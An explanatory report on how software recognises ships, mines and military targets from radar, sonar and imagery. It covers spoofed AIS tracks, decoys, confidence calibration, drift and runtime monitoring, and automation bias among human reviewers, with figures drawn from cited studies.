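| Radar detects an object | AIS reports a ship there | Most direct explanation | Other explanations |
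|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A ship is broadcasting its true position | The software has paired two different ships |
| Yes | No | A ship is not broadcasting | The receiver missed the signal, or the object is a rock, turbine or radar artefact |
| No | Yes | The broadcast is false or faulty | The radar missed a small vessel |
| No | No | The water is empty | The radar missed a vessel that is not broadcasting |

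Analysts often call a ship that does not broadcast on the Automatic Identification System (AIS) a "dark vessel", but many such ships are breaking no rule. International rules require AIS on passenger ships, on other ships above 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, and on those above 500 on other voyages, according to *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues, 2026). Warships are exempt. Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, which a radar image does not show directly.

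Paltrinieri and colleagues built software that estimates a ship's length, width and type from a radar image, then calculates its tonnage from similar ships in a database. In a test on separate images, the tonnage was wrong by 14 percent on average when the software used the ship's true dimensions, and by 58 percent when it used the estimated ones. With an error of 58 percent, a ship of 400 gross tonnage could be estimated at anywhere from about 170 to 630, so the software could not reliably tell whether the ship had to broadcast.

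Many fishing vessels do not regularly broadcast on AIS. ESA's *The Invisible Fleet* (2024) describes a study that compared Sentinel-1 detections with AIS records from 2017 to 2021 and found that about 75 percent of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking. An analysis described by UC Santa Cruz (2022) found that crews hid up to 6 percent of fishing vessel activity by deliberately switching off AIS, sometimes for legitimate reasons. The first figure is a share of vessels and the second is a share of activity, but together they suggest that most of the missing vessels had never broadcast regularly. A missing broadcast therefore justifies a second look but is weak evidence of hostile intent.

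### The xView3 challenge and later results

The best-known public test of ship detection took place from August to November 2021. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, ran it with Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that tracks fishing. Over 2,000 competitors used the xView3 images to develop software for finding illegal fishing. Their models had to find ships and structures, tell the two apart, identify fishing vessels and estimate lengths. To be practical for coastguards, a model had to process a whole image in under 15 minutes on a computer with one graphics processor.

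The organisers scored most tasks by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that finds 77 percent of the objects, with 77 percent of its detections correct, has an F1 of 0.77. The table compares the winning model with a simple model the organisers supplied as a starting point.

| Task | Winner | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting all objects | 0.77 | 0.43 |
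| Detecting objects within 2 km of shore | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Telling vessels from fixed structures | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Telling fishing vessels from others | 0.84 | 0.39 |

The winner's length estimates were off by about 30 percent on average. All the leading models did badly near the shore, where rocks, piers and repeated reflections between structures clutter the image, and no competitor had developed a method specifically for this problem. The winner found large ships more easily than small ones. Small vessels were especially hard to find in the Adriatic, perhaps because more of them there are not made of metal.

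Many of the labels used as correct answers were uncertain. Only 20 percent of the vessel labels in the collection had high confidence, a rating that required an automated detector and a human labeller to agree. The organisers left low-confidence labels out of the scoring. If many of these labels marked small or faint vessels, as seems likely, the scores overstate how well the models would detect the vessels that are hardest to find.

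Later detectors have scored higher, though mostly on different images. The one built by Paltrinieri and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.86 on a public collection with a resolution of 0.5 to 3 metres. On separate images with a resolution of 10 metres, its F1 fell to 0.80, its mean average precision fell from 86 to 67, and its average error in length rose from 8 to 18 percent. Performance often drops when the sensor and location change, and here the coarser resolution probably accounts for much of the drop.

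Vinge, Belenguer-Plomer and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations*, tried to find ships without using the full image. A large pretrained network first compressed Sentinel-1 images from around twelve US ports into lists of numbers 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the images. A second, simpler model then used these lists to decide whether a ship was present. With its threshold lowered from 50 to 46.7 percent, this model achieved a precision of 94 percent and a recall of 84 percent. The lower threshold had raised recall from 79 percent but also increased the false-alarm rate from 2.5 to 5.8 percent.

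Half of the test images contained a ship, a far higher share than in open sea. If only one image in a hundred did, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 13 percent. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because the labels came from AIS. An image of a ship that wasn't transmitting counted as empty, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been real ships. The model was weaker at locating ships and identifying their type. Its position estimates were typically off by 440 to 480 metres for ships under 100 metres long, and its identification of a ship's type depended largely on whether the ship was longer than 100 metres.

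Compression matters because satellites collect images faster than they can send them to the ground. Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues (2026), in *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain*, moved the analysis onto a satellite, CogniSAT-6. Its software finds ships in two successive images of the same area and pairs them by position and size. Paired ships have probably stayed in place, so after the second image the satellite reports only the unpaired ones. Precision and recall for the pairing exceeded 0.8, but a pair counted as correct if position and size agreed, even if the ships were different. If one tanker left an anchorage and another of the same size took its place, the software might miss the change.

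### False tracks of warships

AIS was designed to prevent collisions, and receivers generally accept what a transmitter sends. In February 2021, public tracking sites showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how its analyst Bjorn Bergman found a technical pattern in the false messages that genuine ones lacked, then searched a global database for other tracks with the same pattern. Nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, had such tracks between August 2020 and July 2021.

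Bergman then compared the tracks of 15 vessels with satellite images taken at the same time. None of the images showed a ship at the suspect position, but when the same vessels were broadcasting normally, the images always showed a ship in the right place. One false track put the *Bruce C. Heezen*, a US survey ship 100 metres long, in northern European waters in September 2020. A radar image showed two fishing trawlers of 27 and 35 metres nearby, but no survey ship. Another track showed the British aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* off Ireland with five other warships, but an optical image showed none of them there.

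These comparisons are strong evidence that the tracks of the 15 vessels were false. The other tracks remain suspected cases, many of them because no satellite image coincided with the broadcast. Searching for one pattern would also miss false tracks made with different software. Global Fishing Watch did not establish who created the tracks or how they entered the public data.

In the most serious case, AIS data showed the British destroyer *Defender* and a Dutch frigate sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea on 18 and 19 June 2021. A live webcam showed both ships in port in Odesa, about 300 km away, according to Euronews (2021). A few days later the *Defender* did sail through disputed waters off Crimea, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. If the *Defender* had kept its transmitter off, a false track could have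 shown it closer to shore or making threatening manoeuvres. The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* describes another false track, for a US ship that had never left port.

Merchant ships falsify their positions too. Global Fishing Watch found strong evidence that four tankers broadcast false positions in the Black Sea between January and May 2023, probably to hide visits to Russian ports. Satellite images again helped to show where they had been. But a true broadcast can also mislead. CSIS's *A Wolf in Ship's Clothing* used AIS signals to track the Russian cargo ship *Sparta IV* between Novorossiysk, on the Black Sea, and Tartus in Syria. Satellite images indicated that Russia was using civilian ships on this route to carry arms. Software that correctly labelled the *Sparta IV* a cargo ship would not show whether it was carrying arms.

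### Painted ships and painted quays

Russia has also painted the bows and sterns of some of its ships black to make them look smaller, according to a British defence ministry assessment reported in Forces News' *Pretend planes and silhouettes of subs*. In an optical image, the paint may hide the ends of a hull against dark water, so software that relies on length could choose the wrong class of ship. The paint should have little effect on radar.

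Russian forces at Novorossiysk painted the outline of a submarine on a pier and built a mock conning tower on top of it. The British ministry thought the decoy was probably meant to confuse drone operators. The War Zone's *Submarine Decoy Appears On Russian Naval Base Pier* considered it more likely that the target was missiles that compare camera images with a stored picture. The Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi, in *Russians draw outlines of submarines in the port of Novorossiysk*, notes that painted outlines do not work against radar satellites and considers them ineffective against sharp optical images.

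None of these accounts includes a test with recognition software. The British ministry judged that such measures would probably not reduce Russia's losses. In *Novorossiysk base protection, Ukrainian capabilities in focus after attack on submarine*, Plunkett, Dee and colleagues report that Ukraine attacked a real submarine at the same base in December 2025 and appeared to damage it. This one attack does not show whether the outline ever diverted another weapon.

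### Recognising mines and ships by sound

To search for mines, navies commonly use side-scan sonar, which an underwater drone or a ship carries above the seabed. The sonar sends sound pulses to both sides and builds up an image from the echoes, one strip at a time. A mine on flat sand produces a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it, where the sound could not reach. The length of the shadow is

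Shadow length = *h* × *x* ÷ (*H* − *h*)

where *h* is the height of the mine, *H* the height of the sonar above the seabed and *x* the horizontal distance between them. If the sonar is 10 metres above the seabed, a mine half a metre high casts a shadow of 2.6 metres at a distance of 50 metres, but only 1.3 metres at 25 metres. Software therefore has to recognise the same mine from shadows of very different lengths.

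The seabed changes the image even more. Rocks produce echoes and shadows much like a mine's, and ridges of sand also cast shadows. In soft mud, a mine may sink until it casts no shadow. The US Navy SBIR request for research proposals *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* states that existing software was made for uniform seabeds with little marine life, and that it has difficulty telling targets from clutter in coastal waters with varied seabeds and abundant marine life.

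Passive sonar identifies ships and submarines by the noise they make. A propeller produces a tone at a frequency equal to its revolutions per second times its number of blades. For example, a five-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces a tone at 10 hertz. Engines and pumps add other tones. Software commonly converts the recording into a picture of frequency against time, then classifies it with a neural network much like those used for photographs. The pattern changes when the ship speeds up, and noise from waves, rain, animals or other ships can cover the weaker tones.

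Water temperature also affects which sounds reach the receiver. Sound travels faster in warm water than in cold, and it bends as its speed changes. If a submarine is in cold water where sound travels at 1,450 metres per second, beneath a warmer layer where it travels at 1,480, sound that reaches the boundary at less than about 12 degrees from the horizontal (the angle whose cosine is 1,450 ÷ 1,480) is reflected back down. A receiver in the warm layer may therefore detect the submarine when it is nearby but not when it is far away. The layers shift with the season, so recordings made in March may be poor training data for a system used in August.

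Qian, An and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition*, measured how such changes affect a classifier. Their software sorts underwater transmissions into seven types, such as data signals and steady tones. They trained it only on simulated signals based on real measurements of how sound speed varied with depth at three places in the South China Sea. It was correct 95.3 percent of the time under conditions like those in training, but 74.6 percent on average when the simulated noise, environment or signal settings changed.

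Qian and colleagues then tested the classifier on recordings from two sea trials, where it was correct 91.1 and 94.9 percent of the time. The best competing methods reached about 75 and 72 percent. The simulated tests were probably harder because many of their signals were weaker than the background noise, some with only 16 percent of its power. The sea results are encouraging for training on simulations, but both trials took place in shallow water in the South China Sea. Deliberate transmissions are also more regular than propeller noise or the echo from a mine, so the percentages do not apply to those tasks.

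Fibre-optic cables on the seabed can also be used to detect ships. A passing ship shakes the cable very slightly, and equipment on shore can measure this from changes in the light inside it. In a test of this method, *Sea-Scan* (2026) detected 444 of 454 passing ships and raised 9 false alarms in 454 recordings without a known ship. Six of the ten missed ships were more than 85 km offshore, where the signal was noisier.

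The developers also ran the software on all 4,343 recordings for which AIS showed no ship, and it flagged 42 of them. At the false-alarm rate measured in the test, it would flag about 86 even if none contained a ship, so the number alone is not evidence of ships sailing without AIS. People who reviewed the 42 recordings found tones typical of ships, which is better evidence.

### Retraining mine detectors in days

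Because seabeds differ so much, the US Navy has concentrated on updating its mine-detection models quickly. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit hired five companies for Project AMMO, according to ExecutiveBiz. The companies' tools track how models perform on underwater drones, help engineers retrain the models and send out the new versions. Officials told Bloomberg in 2024 that drones could receive an update by radio when they surfaced, so crews no longer had to take them out of the water. The time needed to update and deploy a model had fallen from six months to less than a week. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy demonstrated this 97 percent reduction at an exercise in autumn 2023.

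The officials also said that the technology had halved the time needed to search the seabed for mines. Missions needed ten fewer sailors and took two days less. Sailors still reviewed the images, but software had mostly taken over telling fish traps from explosives.

The programme has since grown. *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (Axios, 2025) reports that Domino Data Lab, one of the five companies, received the award in 2025, when the work was expanding beyond mines. Stone (2026) reports in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* that the Navy gave the company a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026. The US was then clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer said drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in Hormuz "in a week rather than a year".

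His example was hypothetical, and all these figures measure speed. None of the reports gives the share of mines the models found before or after retraining. Retraining also requires examples, as it did when the US adapted Maven's models to Ukraine, and the Navy might have no sonar images of a new type of mine.

### What errors cost in the Baltic and the Strait of Hormuz

A mine-clearing force has to find practically every mine before it can declare a route safe. If a route contains 20 mines and each has a 95 percent chance of being found, the chance of finding them all is only 36 percent (0.95 to the power of 20). A second search raises this to 95 percent if its errors are independent of those in the first. But if the first search missed a mine because it had sunk into mud, a second search with the same sonar will probably miss it too. False alarms cause delays. Checking 500 suspicious rocks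 at half an hour each would take one team more than ten days of continuous work, during which ships have to wait or risk hitting a mine.

The Baltic combines many of the difficulties described above. It is shallow and crowded, and its water forms layers of different temperature and salinity. It also has wind farms, winter ice in the north and mines from two world wars. Navies publish little about how well their recognition software works there. After ships damaged several undersea cables, NATO began a patrol mission called Baltic Sentry in January 2025. A ship travelling at 10 knots crosses a five-kilometre strip around a cable in about 16 minutes, but Sentinel-1 covers a given place in Europe only about every other day. Radar satellites alone would therefore miss most crossings. Continuous listening through the cable could fill some of the gaps, but a false alarm could send a patrol ship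 to the wrong place, and a wrong match could lead it to board an innocent vessel.

False positions are dangerous there because Russian and NATO warships operate close together. On 26 November 2020, AIS data showed the US destroyer *Roosevelt* four nautical miles inside Russian territorial waters near Kaliningrad. The messages had the same pattern as the false Swedish tracks, and a real intrusion would probably have drawn a public reaction from Russia. But the track was so short that Global Fishing Watch had no satellite image to check it against.

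## Can a system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A recognition system cannot check its labels against what is actually there, so it can only look for signs of error in the network's scores, in the image, or in the stream of images over time. In the US Air Force's missile test, the scores stayed high even though most answers were wrong. Researchers have developed several methods to give better warnings, but each depends on an assumption about the new images.

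### Measuring and correcting confidence scores

A calibrated detector's scores match how often it is right. To measure how far a detector falls short, engineers sort its detections into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share that is correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap:

Calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of detections in the group) × |share correct − average score|

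Suppose 600 of 1,000 detections have an average score of 0.97 and 95 percent of them are correct, while the other 400 have an average score of 0.70 and 57.5 percent are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.125, or about 0.06. Scores can have a low calibration error without being useful. For example, a detector that is right 80 percent of the time and gives every detection a score of 0.8 has no calibration error, but its scores cannot be used to separate correct detections from incorrect ones.

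Recalibration corrects the scores after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs *z* by a number *T* before turning them into probabilities:

Probability of class *c* = exp(*z*_c ÷ *T*) ÷ sum over all classes *k* of exp(*z*_k ÷ *T*)

If the raw outputs are 4 for "launcher" and 1 for "lorry", the probability of "launcher" is 95 percent with *T* = 1 and 82 percent with *T* = 2, but the label stays the same. Engineers choose the *T* that best fits a set of labelled images not used in training. Another method, isotonic regression, uses such images to replace each score with the share of detections near that score that were correct, and never gives a higher score a lower value. Both methods assume that scores will relate to accuracy in the field as they did in those images.

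Calibration also depends on what counts as a correct detection. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) studied thermal drone images in which a person covers 0.09 percent of the picture on average. If the detector's box is two pixels too far to the side and one too low, its overlap with the correct box is 0.87 for a person measuring 32 by 96 pixels, but only 0.30 for one measuring 4 by 12. The usual rule requires an overlap of at least half, so the second detection counts as an error even though an operator would see the box on the person. When Zhang and Su trained a detector to match its scores to this rule, its calibration error rose, for example from 0.069 to 0.076 where people stood out least from the background. A rule based on the distance between the boxes gave lower errors, and isotonic regression reduced them further.

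### Passing doubtful cases to an analyst

In selective prediction, a system keeps the results with high scores and passes the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose 800 of 1,000 detections are right. The system keeps the 600 with the highest scores, of which 570 are right, and refers the other 400 to analysts. Of the detections it keeps, 95 percent are correct, compared with 80 percent of the whole set. The analysts receive 170 of the 200 errors (85 percent) while checking 40 percent of the detections. A random selection of 400 would contain about 80 errors.

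This can work with poorly calibrated scores, as long as wrong detections tend to score lower than right ones. It doesn't help with missed objects, which have no score, and this is a serious gap because shift often causes misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an earlier test of a detector designed to assess its own reliability. Researchers trained it on one collection of street scenes and ran it on another, and most of its errors were missed objects.

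Suppose the same system moves to a region where only 250 of 1,000 detections are right, but the scores stay as high as before. It again keeps 600 detections and refers 400 to analysts. If the scores no longer separate right detections from wrong ones, only 150 of the 600 are right. The number of wrong detections that nobody reviews has risen from 30 to 450, but the analysts can't tell this from their workload, which is unchanged.

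In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial scenes with simulated cloud and other distortions. Under the heaviest cloud, the networks' average accuracy fell to 15 percent, but their confidence scores stayed so high that they would have referred almost no images to a person. Adjusting the scores with temperature scaling did not fix this. Another method roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

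Under heavy cloud, networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images became more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. On two collections where every network received the same colour images, calibration error rose from about 0.02 for both groups on clear images to 0.44 for the satellite group and 0.25 for the other under heavy cloud. Lehmann and colleagues found that cloud changed the satellite networks' internal summaries of the images less, although those summaries lost just as much useful information. The networks named whole scenes rather than finding vehicles, and software could catch this failure by measuring cloud cover. But few developers seem to look for such failures. Of 152 papers presenting pretrained networks for satellite and aerial images, none reported a calibration measure.

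Detectors can avoid overconfidence in bad conditions. In the road tests of *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), detectors of the YOLO family had low calibration error in both clear and bad weather, while DETR, which has a different design, had the largest error. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also cites a test in which isotonic regression improved calibration in fog, though the fog still made the bounding boxes less accurate. With better confidence scores, a system can send more of the doubtful cases to analysts, but its detections do not improve.

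### Disagreement among several models

Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting points and compare their answers. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) describes the usual form, an ensemble that averages the networks' outputs with equal weight. If five networks give "launcher" probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.40 and 0.35, the average is 0.70 and the standard deviation is about 0.27, which is wide enough to justify a second look.

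The method assumes that the networks will make different errors on difficult images. If all five learned from the same photographs to associate launchers with sand, they may all label a lorry in the desert as a launcher, and their agreement will make the wrong label look more certain.

A version that needs less computation, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times and switches off a random selection of its units each time. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) tested it on radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They left one type out of the training data and checked whether the network's outputs varied more for ships of that type than for the others. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unknown ship gets a higher uncertainty value than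 a randomly chosen known one. Guessing would score 50 percent, and dropout scored between 49 and 52 percent, even with the best of six pretrained networks in each case.

Disagreement could still be a warning sign despite that result, because Awais and colleagues applied dropout only to the small classifier at the end of the network. Lehmann and colleagues found that ensembles did not prevent the decline under distortion either, but they too left the large pretrained part of each network unchanged. Entirely separate networks might disagree more, but they would need several times as much computing.

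### Recognising unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection looks for images unlike the training data. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, used a common method based on nearest neighbours. It works in four steps:

1. Run a set of reference images through the network and record the numbers in its last hidden layer, which summarise each image.
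2. Measure the distance from each summary to its nearest neighbour.
3. Set a threshold that only 1 percent of these distances exceed.
4. Flag any new image whose summary is farther than this from its nearest reference image.

Rainey and colleagues, most of them at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained networks to recognise ten vehicle types in simulated radar images with heavy added noise. They then measured the share of images flagged and the accuracy on several other image sets. The ranges cover four networks.

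| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar images, similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real radar images, steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects, or pure noise | 100% | Not applicable |

The method flagged many of the clean simulated images, which the networks classified very well, but fewer of the real images, on which they made more errors. At the steeper angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate, although that set had only 114 images. Rainey and colleagues concluded that such flags cannot replace a measure of accuracy. The flags were still somewhat useful within the real images at similar angles, where the networks correctly classified 52 to 78 percent of flagged images and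 76 to 92 percent of the rest.

Awais and colleagues found similar limits with two simpler distance measures. The best AUROC for the distance to the average ship of each known type was 88 percent for unknown tankers in images with a resolution of about 1.5 metres. In images with a resolution of about 20 metres, it was 48 percent for tankers, slightly worse than guessing. The two measures also did little to reveal when the system had confused one known type with another, often scoring close to 50 percent.

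Some methods use unlabelled images from the new area. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and Robinson, 2024) introduces TARDIS, which sorts such images into familiar and unfamiliar by the network's internal activity and then trains a second classifier to tell the two apart. It matched the best existing methods in tests with 17 combinations of familiar and shifted data. Like the other methods, it detects that an image is unfamiliar, which does not necessarily mean the network is wrong about it.

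### Sets of labels with a stated coverage rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain how to add it to almost any classifier so that the sets contain the correct label at a chosen rate. If α is the accepted error rate, the guarantee is

Probability that the set contains the correct label ≥ 1 − α

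Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025, *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*) applied conformal prediction to drone images of seven kinds of event, such as floods and traffic collisions. He set aside 261 labelled images for calibration. For each one, the simplest version of the method calculates 1 minus the probability the network gave the correct label, so a high value means a poor fit. For a coverage rate of 90 percent, the threshold is the 236th smallest value (262 × 0.9, rounded up). If that value is 0.7, the set of possible labels for a new image includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A vehicle with probabilities of 0.55 for "launcher", 0.35 for "fuel truck" and 0.10 for "lorry" would get the set "launcher or fuel truck".

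With three different networks, the prediction sets contained the correct label 89 to 91 percent of the time and held fewer than two of the seven labels on average. An analyst can see from the size of a set how ambiguous the image is. In *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio built such sets for radar target recognition with only a few real images for training and calibration. Researchers have also extended the method to the bounding boxes that detectors produce, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes.

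The guarantee is an average over all images, so it can hold even when the system fails on a rare class. If 90 percent of vehicles are lorries and 10 percent are launchers, sets that contain the correct label for 99 percent of lorries but only 9 percent of launchers still reach 90 percent overall. If launchers become more common, overall coverage falls. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage fell below the guaranteed rate when the images or the class frequencies changed.

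The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which in practice means that the calibration images and the new ones come from the same distribution. Researchers have relaxed this condition but not removed it. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes two adjustments. One gives more weight to the calibration images most typical of the new conditions, and works if the weights are right. The other gives more weight to recent images, and the coverage it guarantees depends on how far the data have drifted. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) chooses among several calibration collections according to which best represents the new image. It still assumes that every kind of new image had some chance of appearing in at least one collection, which may not be true of an image showing a launcher that nobody has photographed before.

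Reducing a conformal prediction set to a single answer brings back false confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that this can produce very high confidence for an unfamiliar input. A common formula bases confidence in the best label on how badly the second-best label fits. When an object is unlike anything in the training data, every label fits badly, so the formula gives high confidence even though the best label is also a poor fit.

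### Monitoring a stream of images for drift

A single image may reveal little about a change of season or sensor, but a group of images can. Drift monitors compare a window of recent images with a reference set. One standard test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, uses

*D* = largest value of |*F*_reference(*x*) − *F*_window(*x*)|

where *F*(*x*) is the share of images in which some property, such as brightness, is at most *x*. If 80 percent of the reference images but only 30 percent of the recent ones are below a certain brightness, *D* is at least 0.5. The monitor raises an alarm when *D* is larger than chance would readily explain.

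Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared three free software tools. They trained networks on one collection of aerial scenes and tested them on two others, which differed in geography and collection method. The smallest network's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 84.4 percent on one of the two. Alibi-Detect and NannyML checked images in windows of 16, 32 or 64, while PyTorch-OOD scored each image separately.

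Detection generally improved with larger windows of images. One test in Alibi-Detect found most shifts with 16 images, while one in NannyML missed many until the windows were larger. Scores for single images were weaker. For the smallest network, on the collection where its accuracy fell most, their AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77. A threshold that caught 95 percent of the shifted images would also have flagged 83 to 88 percent of the familiar ones.

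Scoring an image took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds. Almansour and Tonguz were interested in drones, but they ran the tests on an Nvidia Tesla T4, a data-centre graphics processor, so the delay on a small onboard computer is unknown. They also left out the time needed to run the recognition network and to collect a window of images, which may be much longer. Collecting 64 images takes about a minute for a drone that films one new scene per second and about two months for a satellite that photographs an area once a day.

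A drift alarm signals that something has changed, but does not identify which detections are wrong. Harvested fields may trigger it even when the detector still finds every launcher, while three images from a failing camera may have no noticeable effect on a window of 64 images. A test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, run once a minute, would also raise about 14 false alarms a day.

### When an opponent aims for a high score

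An opponent who can calculate changes to an image can search for one that produces a wrong label with a high score. If the opponent also knows how the monitor works, they can exclude changes that would trigger it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that manipulated inputs may also defeat conformal prediction. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection* cites a defence that uses networks whose outputs can change only slowly as the image changes. Such defences normally cover changes up to a stated size, which tyres on a bomber's wings could easily exceed.

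Making a good decoy requires no calculation of how to fool the network. An inflatable launcher that looks real in the image gets a high score, several networks agree on it, and the image resembles the training data. The conformal set may contain only "launcher", and nothing in the image would reveal the error.

### Enforcing the operating envelope in software

The operating envelope is the range of sensors, places, weather and object types for which people have tested and approved a system. Software can enforce part of it with fixed rules. For example, before a launcher detector analyses an image, the software might check that the image comes from an approved camera, that the aircraft was between 1,000 and 3,000 metres up, that the camera pointed 30 to 60 degrees below the horizontal, and that the location and month are on an approved list. If any check fails, the software withholds the labels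 and sends the image to an analyst.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined such rules with two other checks for a network that finds runways in images from landing aircraft. The first check compared the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees to either side. The second compared four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of visible edges, with those of the training images. The third ran after the network and compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training. The table gives shares of all 2,212 test images.

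| Check | Images with errors that it rejected | Good images that it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

The network made an error on 20.2 percent of the images, and the three checks together caught about half of these errors. But they also rejected so many images the network had analyzed correctly that it was still wrong on 17.7 percent of the remaining ones, hardly better than without the checks. In simulated heavy fog, the check on image properties rejected about 95 percent of the images, although the network was right on 71 percent of them. Dario and colleagues concluded that such checks still reject too many correctly analyzed images for safety-critical use.

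The position check was almost no better than chance at finding errors, which appeared in 22 percent of the images it rejected. It can still be worth having, because nobody has evidence of how well the system works outside the envelope. It is also easy to inspect and test, unlike a threshold on a network's internal values. But software can enforce only limits it can measure. It can check altitude from navigation data, but no instrument on the aircraft reports when the opponent starts using a new camouflage net. False navigation signals could also make an aircraft appear to be inside its envelope when it is not.

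If the software simply withholds its labels when a check fails, the map shows an empty field, just as it would if the detector had searched the field and found nothing. Marking the area as "not analysed" avoids this confusion and shows the analyst where to look.

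## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Recognition software leaves the final check to people. To correct a wrong "missile launcher" label, a reviewer needs time to study the image and evidence other than the detection itself, such as the original image, an older picture of the site or a radar pass. The reviewer also needs the skill to tell a launcher from a fuel truck in a grainy picture and the authority to reject the label while a commander waits for targets.

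Even reviewers who have all of these may show automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it adequately. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for example by accepting it when the software labels a shed as a launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something, such as a real launcher, because the software raised no alert.

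### False boxes and unmarked targets

People find errors of omission much harder to avoid. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference at Sandia National Laboratories, a US research centre. Online participants had to decide whether a cloudy grey image contained a T among similar L-like shapes. Without help, people found about 74 percent of the Ts. Other participants had help from simulated software that drew a box around each supposed T, and the researchers controlled how often it was wrong. The table shows how many of the software's errors people corrected.

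| Software accuracy | False boxes rejected (mixed errors) | Unmarked Ts found (mixed errors) | False boxes rejected (no other errors) | Unmarked Ts found (no other errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% | 78% | 48% |
| 80% | 97% | 67% | 74% | 43% |
| 90% | 89% | 52% | 64% | 37% |

The workers in the tests with mixed errors had a record of good results, which probably explains their higher scores. But they still found fewer of the unmarked Ts than ordinary participants did without any software. People could reject a false box by looking at one letter, but they had to search the whole image to find an unmarked T.

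Software that was right 90 percent of the time still raised overall accuracy to 96 percent, from 80 percent without help. Suppose an area holds 100 launchers, and analysts working alone find 74. If the software marks 90 and the analysts find 40 percent of the other ten, the total rises to 94. If snow then reduces the number the software marks to 40, and the analysts search unmarked areas no harder than before, the total falls to 64, fewer than the 74 they would have found alone.

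Matzen and colleagues did not see such a loss. Participants were more accurate with the software than alone, even when it was right only half the time, and those who recognised its poor performance searched more carefully. But the software's accuracy stayed the same throughout each test, so the results do not show how people react when software they have learned to trust suddenly gets worse. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, who tested person detectors on drone images, recommend telling operators the conditions in which a detector fails and not using it as the main search method in those conditions.

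### Do people follow wrong advice?

The largest military experiment on automation bias, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

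Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. They concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, their main measure counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows who was easily influenced rather than who made more mistakes.

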